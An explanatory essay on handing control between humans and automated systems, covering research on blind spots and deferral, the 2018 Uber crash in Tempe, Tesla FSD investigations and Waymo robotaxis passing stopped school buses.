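Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that they do not handle joint blind spots. This omission matters because the method learns from disagreement, and the human and the agent may not disagree in a blind spot they share. If both keep up their speed on black ice, the demonstration yields two "safe" labels. The three shares in the equations add up to 1, so there is no fourth share for joint blind spots. The rule also allows only two choices, the human or the agent. With p_a at 0.90 and p_h at 0.95, the agent drives on, although slowing down or stopping would be sensible.

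The human and the agent can easily share blind spots, even in the paper's own examples. Neither has experience with a large red fruit or an ambulance in a line of trucks. When Waymo robotaxis encountered stopped school buses on real roads, both a car and its remote helper made mistakes.

Different machines can fail on the same routes. *AgentMoT* (2026) tested three kinds of learned driving controller on 139 simulated training routes. At least one run failed on 61 routes, and on 32 of those, all three controllers failed at least once. A person and a machine probably have less in common than three machines do, but their errors could still overlap.

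### The human was a program

No person drove in the 2019 experiments. In Catcher, the agent and the "human" both used linear Q-learning and differed only in the world they had trained in.

This matters most for the human blind spots, because the demonstrations contain no trucks and the clone has to guess what the human would do near one. If a program that has never encountered a truck stands in for the human, the guess may be good, since the program and its clone have the same gap in their experience. But a person who avoids trucks still knows that they are wide and slow to stop, and may drive well among them. For such a person, the method would mislabel gaps in the demonstrations as blind spots.

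Like the 2018 method, this one needs features that correlate with the danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances. The software could hand over in those cases but would miss the rest. Modern networks that drive from camera images have no ready-made list of features to search. The paper suggests building a library of features, such as detectors for particular objects, but does not test this.

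### Telling a blind spot from a slip

The 2019 method gives the same label to a driver's random swerve and a driver's real weakness. This hardly matters for deciding who drives next, but it matters a lot for helping the driver, because a warning light for vehicles outside the driver's view doesn't correct carelessness, and more practice doesn't help the driver see those vehicles.

Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, tried to separate the two with the Generative Error Model. In this model, an observer who knows the true situation watches a person or machine perform a task and infers the cause of the errors.

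The model assumes that every action comes about in the same way. A list b of zeros and ones determines which features of the world the actor cannot see. The actor fills each gap with an assumption, for example that an object of unknown colour is green, and then takes the best action for the world as assumed. With probability η, however, the actor slips and does something at random. Given the recorded states s and actions a, Bayes' rule turns this around:

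$$P(b, \eta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(b)\,P(\eta)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, b, \eta)$$

The first test used a colour-blind agent on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, and 10% of its actions were random. From 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent saw its distance from the object but not the colour. The model also found that the agent mostly behaved as if every object were green. Its estimate of the rate of random actions was much less accurate, at 40%, the highest value allowed.

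The second test used real people in a mock kitchen. They had two minutes to memorise three recipes and then prepared 25 dishes, with a one-minute refresher after every five. The researchers had deliberately made the salt and sugar indistinguishable. People confused the two in about 7% of the 2,420 recorded actions and made other mistakes in about 17%.

The model can distinguish accidents from blind spots by how often a mistake recurs. In an invented example, a cook can choose one of 14 ingredients or serve the dish at each step, which makes 15 possible actions. If 20% of actions are random, a cook who reaches for sugar will take salt by accident about once in 75 attempts. A cook who can't tell the jars apart will take salt about half the time, or every time after settling on the wrong jar. Three swaps in four attempts would therefore point strongly to a blind spot.

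The model identified exactly the right pair of hidden ingredients in about 30% of cases, compared with about 0.2% for a random guess among the 470 possible combinations of up to three ingredients. When the researchers fixed the slip rate at 1%, the model could attribute little of people's forgetfulness to slips, so it wrongly inferred extra blind spots. Even a bad estimate of the slip rate is apparently better than assuming that people hardly ever slip.

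The observer can use a recipe to judge which actions are right, but most of driving has no such recipe. The Generative Error Model also uses "blind spot" more narrowly than the 2019 paper, only for features that the actor cannot observe. A driver who sees trucks clearly but always brakes too late behind them has a human blind spot by the value-gap definition, but the model would classify those errors as slips.

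### Learning to defer

A larger body of research, called learning to defer, studies a simpler version of the hand-off, in which a classifier either answers a question itself or passes it to an expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and give the standard rule. For an input x with correct answer y, the system defers if the expert's answer m is at least as likely to be correct as the classifier's best guess:

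$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

A classifier that is 70% sure of its answer should defer to an expert who is right 90% of the time on such inputs, but not to one who is right 60% of the time. An ordinary confidence threshold would make the same choice with either expert. Learning to defer uses nearly the same comparison as the 2019 hand-off rule, but gives ties to the expert. The bigger difference is that it trains on examples with both the expert's answer and the correct one, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues had no correct answers outside the simulator. If the examples contain no ambulances, the system has no basis for learning that the expert is better at recognising them.

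The classifier can also adapt to the expert. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar trained models to maximize the whole team's accuracy, which focuses the machine's learning on the cases people find hard. In scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, the teams did better than either people or machines alone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) applies the same principle to a simulated car by training the driving policy to complement a given human policy.

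Handing over the whole decision can waste information, however. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine observes one feature and the expert another, and either one deciding alone does worse than a predictor that has both. In a car, the driver may recognise the ambulance while the radar measures the distance to the vehicle behind more exactly, and a complete handover would discard the radar reading.

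People's accuracy also changes over the course of a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They therefore based the deferral rule partly on the expert's recent successes and failures. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted over time, this beat the standard method on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. It could be harder to use with tired drivers, because the system learns how the expert is doing only from the cases it hands over. A car that rarely hands over would have little recent evidence about its driver.

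### Hand-offs that allow for human error

Much of the theory still treats the human as the standard. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for instance, analyses a car that hands control to an expert in unfamiliar conditions, and uses the expert's policy as the reference for the rest of the trip. But several recent projects in driving and robotics allow for the possibility that the human may be wrong.

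*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that processes both images and text to choose between the driver's plan and the car's, or to combine them. The model receives camera images, the driver's actions and the car's plan, and infers from these what the driver intends. In one scenario, the car plans to continue at 20 mph while the driver brakes hard and glances to the left. The model detects an approaching fire truck, infers that the driver wants to yield, and flags continuing as potentially dangerous. The car's planner doesn't need to be uncertain, because the driver's braking is enough to start the comparison.

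People who reviewed the system's decisions agreed with 92% of them. But the driver's plans were scripted, some correct and some incorrect. The tests therefore measure how well the software judges what a driver is already doing, and provide little evidence about whether it could predict a driver's mistakes.

The best evidence here on real people's errors comes from robot arms. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot in three tasks and take over when they saw fit. The researchers then trained a separate program to do each task well and used its value function to score the corrections, which is essentially the 2019 value-gap test applied to people. The corrections scored worse than both the trained program's actions and people's demonstrations. Some of that gap may not be error, since a person might grasp an object from the left where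 the program would grasp it from the right, and both can succeed.

People also tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than at the action that caused the trouble. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) explains why this is a problem for training. If a robot veers off its path and the supervisor reacts late, the recording shows how to recover from a large error but not how to correct a small one.

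Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give their robot a bonus for actions taken during a correction, instead of treating the correction as the right answer. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions without requiring it to copy them. They leave the bonus out of a separate value estimate, because otherwise the robot would learn to value the mistakes that prompt the human to step in. Their method raised success rates by 10% to 50% over competing methods.

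Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, built the human's likely usefulness into the decision to ask. Their software learns to predict how much a robot would explore on its own and how much progress would follow a person's help. It tends to send an alert when the first is low and the second is high. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking its object detections, in three ten-minute sessions each:

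| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts followed by help and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | – |
| Fixed rule (robot stuck or making no progress) | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% |
| Learned | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% |

It is less clear how much of this comes from modelling the human. In simulation with novice helpers, the robot explored 217 m² with the full system and 216 m² without the prediction of human usefulness. With expert helpers, it explored 232 and 225 m². The prediction had a clearer effect in the ten seconds after an alert, raising progress with novices from 8 to 12 m². A stopped robot is also an easy failure to notice, unlike a car that drives past an ambulance while showing no uncertainty.

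In a car, human errors may be at their worst just after the hand-off. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 young drivers in a simulator that asked them to take over at 100 km/h, four to ten seconds before a work zone. Each driver took over 32 times, sometimes after watching the road and sometimes after watching a video, reading or playing a phone game. By the paper's figures, about 350 of the 1,312 takeovers (more than one in four) ended in a collision.

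The software models each driver as someone who misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that loom up quickly, and acts with a delay. It re-estimates the size of each weakness from the last half-second of driving, then simulates the next three seconds. In a sample of 200 takeovers that ended in collisions, it predicted 89.5% of the crashes at least half a second ahead, compared with 41.5% for a model of a rational driver. At two seconds ahead, it predicted 58.5% and the rational model predicted none. Because every takeover in the sample ended in a crash, the test doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, which designers would need to know before letting a car overrule its driver.

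## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and drivers who supervise automation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The software had misjudged the woman's path and the operator was looking at her phone, so neither was a good choice for a rule that gives control to whichever party is less likely to err.

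The car's log recorded what the software did, and a cabin camera recorded the operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timing to fractions of a second.

### The last six seconds

The road was dry and most of the street lamps were working. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected the woman, about 107 metres ahead and to the left. The car also had cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

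| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
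| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 1 | | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |
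| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the predicted path kept resetting

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the goal typical of its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

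Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate her speed and direction, so just after each change it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. If a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that she was a vehicle or a bicycle travelling along the next lane. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

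Even if the software had correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of a block. Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies.

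This differs from the ambulance example, where the gap comes from training. The labels probably came from a trained model, but engineers chose the goals and the rule that erased the history. The label had also changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, which was a sign that something was wrong. A more cautious design could have slowed the car for any object it couldn't label consistently.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross midblock. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This is a good result, but because the engineers already knew about this case, it is weak evidence of how the software would handle hazards they had not thought of.

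### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently and unnecessarily.

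The software gave no alert at the start of that second. If the danger remained at the end, the software checked whether braking as hard as its limits allowed could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked that hard. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator therefore got her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on it.

Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented the crash on its own. Deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later removed the wait, raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.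 With those settings, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

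### Where the operator was looking

Records from a streaming service show that the operator's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found from cabin video that, while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her longest glance, on an earlier pass along the same road, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than half a kilometre. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet operators use to report problems, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

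The operator could have seen the pedestrian. In a police test on the same road at night, an officer driving the car slowly spotted a colleague in dark clothing, with a bicycle, from 194 metres. The NTSB allowed for the curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact at full speed, and a braking car would take longer to reach the same spot.

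The software detected an object but could not represent a person walking across the road at that point. The operator would have recognised a person there at a glance but was not looking.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB included the software's errors in its findings but not in the probable cause. It reasoned that an experimental system is bound to fail sometimes, so safety depends on the safeguards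 that back it up.

About five months before the March 2018 crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos, but when they did, usually after a report, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's videos.

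The report blames the operator for failing to monitor the system, but it also concludes from decades of research that "humans are very poor at this task". Watching a television show at the wheel was a deliberate breach of the rules. Still, a company that has hundreds of people monitor such systems should expect some of them to stop watching the road.

### Why supervising is harder than it looks

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before there were automated cars. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle what they couldn't automate.

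One remaining task is to watch for rare faults. Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this job, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. In Tempe, the alarm depended on the same software that had misjudged the woman's path.

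Trust in automation can also weaken supervision. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites studies in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. Software that fails less often can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

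The operator in Tempe had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times in automated mode, or about 820 miles. If the software made a dangerous error once every 5,000 miles on average, she had about an 85% chance of encountering none on those trips, and she would have learned from them that looking away was harmless. At the same rate, Uber's 50,000 trips on the route would have produced more than 100 dangerous errors. The risk would therefore be obvious in the company's totals, even though each supervisor's experience was too short to reveal it.

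Trust probably explains the driver's behaviour better than tired attention does. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, longer than the half hour Bainbridge gives as the limit for sustained attention, but she started streaming before the car left for the road. The software predicted no conflict, so the car kept going smoothly and gave her no reason to look up. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault until it is too late to correct, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

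Rare failures also give the supervisor little practice. Physical skills fade with disuse, and knowledge is harder to retrieve when people seldom need it. But supervisors usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

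### Taking over at speed

How much warning a driver needs depends on speed. Suppose that a driver at 65 mph (29 metres per second) needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. This is an assumption, and real times vary a lot. With a reaction time t, speed v and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The first term is 29.06 × 2.5, or about 73 metres, which the car covers before the driver does anything. The second term adds about 47 metres if the car brakes as well as the Volvo could on the dry road in Tempe. The total is about 120 metres, more than the 107 metres at which Uber's software first detected the woman.

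The Tempe log contains one real takeover, about 19 minutes before the crash. The system announced that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. She apparently responded well enough to an alarm, but she failed to catch a problem that set off no alarm in time.

Drivers who take the wheel in time can still crash. In the simulator experiment by Sun and colleagues, the request to take over came 111 to 278 metres before the work zone, in theory enough distance to stop or change lanes, yet more than one in four takeovers ended in a collision. Drivers on real roads might do worse, because they may go months without a takeover, while those in the experiment practised repeatedly. But the simulator drivers may also have been less careful, because a simulated crash hurts nobody.

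Bainbridge offers a plausible reason for such results. A person who controls a process by hand learns its current state and what it is likely to do next. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. A driver who looks up from a game has a few seconds to find out which lanes are free, how fast the traffic is moving and what the car is about to do. Bainbridge saw no role for human takeover in failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that the process should not be built if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

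### Tesla's drivers as supervisors

Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that gives a similar task to ordinary customers. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that about 3.2 million vehicles have it.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws while Full Self Driving (FSD) was engaged. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most incidents, the car ran a red light or entered a lane of oncoming traffic. In six crashes, the car ran a red light at an intersection and hit other vehicles. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests the kind of repeatable error that defines a blind spot.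 By December, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the count had risen to at least 80 incidents, according to EVMagz.

The investigation into poor visibility is older and more advanced. NHTSA began it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and separate software is supposed to warn the driver when glare, dust or something similar impairs them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is examining six more incidents. Electrek reported in March 2026 that a third federal inquiry concerned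 how Tesla reports crashes.

NHTSA is investigating these allegations and has not concluded that FSD is defective. The documents describe what the cars did in some detail but omit where the drivers were looking and, in most cases, whether they tried to intervene.

Of the 58 incidents in the October 2025 list, 44 came from complaints to NHTSA, and only three of those involved a crash. The other 14 came from media accounts and from crash reports that companies have to file, and 11 of them were crashes. Many of the people who complained must have noticed the error in time, or been lucky. Neither group of incidents can show how often supervision works, because the complaints are skewed toward errors that didn't end in a crash and the other reports toward those that did. Measuring that would require a count of all the errors, including those that drivers corrected without telling anyone.

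Some drivers may have had no chance to intervene. In some reported incidents, FSD moved into an oncoming lane with little notice, and in others it stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection. A driver waiting at a red light expects the car to stay there. If it pulls away at a gentle 2 m/s² and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, it has already moved more than six metres, possibly into cross traffic. NHTSA is therefore asking whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", which is a separate question from whether the driver was paying attention.

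Fatal crashes continued during 2026. In June, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another case, in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three more deadly crashes in federal records. The reports leave open whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. "Engaged" doesn't mean that the software caused the crash, and redactions in the public records make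 it hard for outsiders to determine whether it did.

Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times. The company has said little publicly about the individual investigations. It did not immediately respond to reporters' questions when NHTSA opened the traffic-law investigation, according to Carrier Management (2025), or when the visibility investigation moved up a stage, according to TTNews. But it has changed its software. NHTSA understands that Tesla acted on the problem at the Joppa intersection, and Tesla began work on a better detector for impaired cameras the day after it reported the fatal visibility crash.

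By Tesla's own analysis, the improved detector might have made a difference in only three of the nine visibility crashes. Tesla said in 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know which cars had the improved detector, and it said that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

Tesla tells customers and investors that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Even if the claim were true, it would describe FSD with a driver supervising, since drivers correct some of its mistakes. It would not show that the software is safe on its own, and drivers who believe it is safe on its own have less reason to watch.

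### How well driver monitoring works

If drivers can't be relied on to watch the road, the car can monitor their attention. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which the driver had relied too much on automation, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that immediately alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also went back to two people per car.

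In the Tempe video, seven of the operator's glances away from the road in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a monitor with a three-second limit would have sounded about seven times. The last alert would have come three seconds before impact. If she took 2.5 seconds to react, she would have had half a second left, too little to stop. The earlier alerts, on this and previous trips, would have been more valuable because they might have broken her habit of looking away or led Uber to stop her from driving.

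The effect of driver monitoring depends on what happens after an alert. Uber could retrain or dismiss an operator, but a private driver has no supervisor to read the reports. In April 2024, NHTSA found that Tesla's driver-assistance features did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, according to *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*. Tesla has updated its software many times in the more than two years since, but not every update has demanded more attention. According to EVMagz, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that one FSD update allowed texting in some driving situations.

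A camera can measure where a driver is looking but not whether the driver has understood what is there. An older remedy, making plant operators keep a written log of the instruments, had a similar weakness. Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver can likewise face the road for an hour and still be slow to realise that the car isn't braking. Better monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe, where the operator had seconds to react but was on her phone. It would help much less when an attentive driver's car suddenly turns into oncoming traffic.

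On 3 September 2026, Tesla also put a small number of driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees that the car is about to make a mistake cannot take over in the usual way.

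## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to correct mistakes, and the company's remote assistants respond only when a car sends them a question. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus but drove on after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer to its question.

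Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The bus signals them to stop by flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side.

### How a courtesy feature sent cars past buses

Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software determines that the car may be in the way of one, it can make the car drive on. Waymo publicly explained what went wrong with this feature in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025.

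Waymo says the feature began causing this problem with a software release of 20 August 2025, which went into broad use in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

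Neither the courtesy feature nor the new predictions look dangerous alone. Engineers who tested the courtesy feature with the old predictions would have seen no problem. They could also have found the new predictions better overall and missed what happened at bus stops. Whatever tests Waymo ran, it didn't find the problem with the combination before release.

Waymo didn't say whether the prediction method is a trained model, so the case is not clear evidence of a failure of learning. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes that he would expect end-to-end machine learning to struggle in rare situations with their own rules. For instance, a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. He doesn't claim that this weakness caused the incidents.

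An Austin school transport official complained that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News. But a car would also stop briefly and then move off if Waymo's explanation is correct. Either way, the cars repeated one kind of error in one kind of situation, and Waymo described the defect without mentioning any uncertainty in the software or any request for help. The error is therefore an agent blind spot, whether or not training produced it.

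### What the bus cameras recorded

Austin's school district has had cameras on the stop arms of all its buses since 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. By 20 November 2025, the district had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was off the road.

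These 19 cases probably had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's cases are not among them. Some videos show cars that did not stop at all, or that passed the first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus. The district's count starts on 19 August, weeks before the faulty release was in broad use, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passes between May 2025 and January 2026. If any of those occurred before the August release, the changed predictions can't have caused them.

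The best-known Atlanta case, on 22 September, also looks different. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo told reporters that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there. A car that can't detect the signals needs another way to tell that children may be about to cross.

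William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, looked into the Austin cases and found that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, he objected that people were reporting similar situations as if they were identical. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less reassuring about the repair, since each distinct fault would need its own fix.

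It is hard to tell how common such passes were in other cities. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing a robotaxi pass a stopped bus. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented cases, but that is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone was looking for them.

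### The fix and the recall

On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first case that the company links to the defect, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers noticed such events becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November.

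The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus with active signals. This fix is sensible because it should work even when the software wrongly predicts what the bus will do. But it works only if the software recognises that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are on.

A recall in the United States is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect or don't meet a safety standard, together with a remedy. A software fix doesn't require taking the car to a workshop. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and had updated them more than three weeks before it filed, so it had no customers to notify and no repairs left to make. TechCrunch's *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* notes that companies often file after the fix, and that the filing still matters. Waymo's filing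 put its explanation and dates on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the 19 passes had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. All 19 took place by 14 November, while Waymo was still updating cars, so those five may have involved cars with the old software. Waymo reassured the district too early, but the five passes don't show that the new software failed.

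On 1 December, two weeks after the last update, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that was loading students, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. He said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, which makes this case harder to explain away than the earlier ones. On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By 23 January 2026, the district's count of such incidents had reached 23.

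Four more passes in nearly ten weeks is a much slower pace than 19 in the first twelve and a half weeks, even allowing for about three weeks of school holidays. The fix probably helped, but the numbers are small, and bus drivers and Waymo's staff may also have become more careful once the problem was public.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo robotaxi that responded correctly at first but then passed a stopped school bus. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin when it stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider.

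An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

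Under the hand-off rule from the simulated highway, control should go to whoever is less likely to err. Here, the software had already chosen the safe action, and its uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request for help, as designers want when it meets a known unknown. The hand-off then replaced the correct decision with a wrong one.

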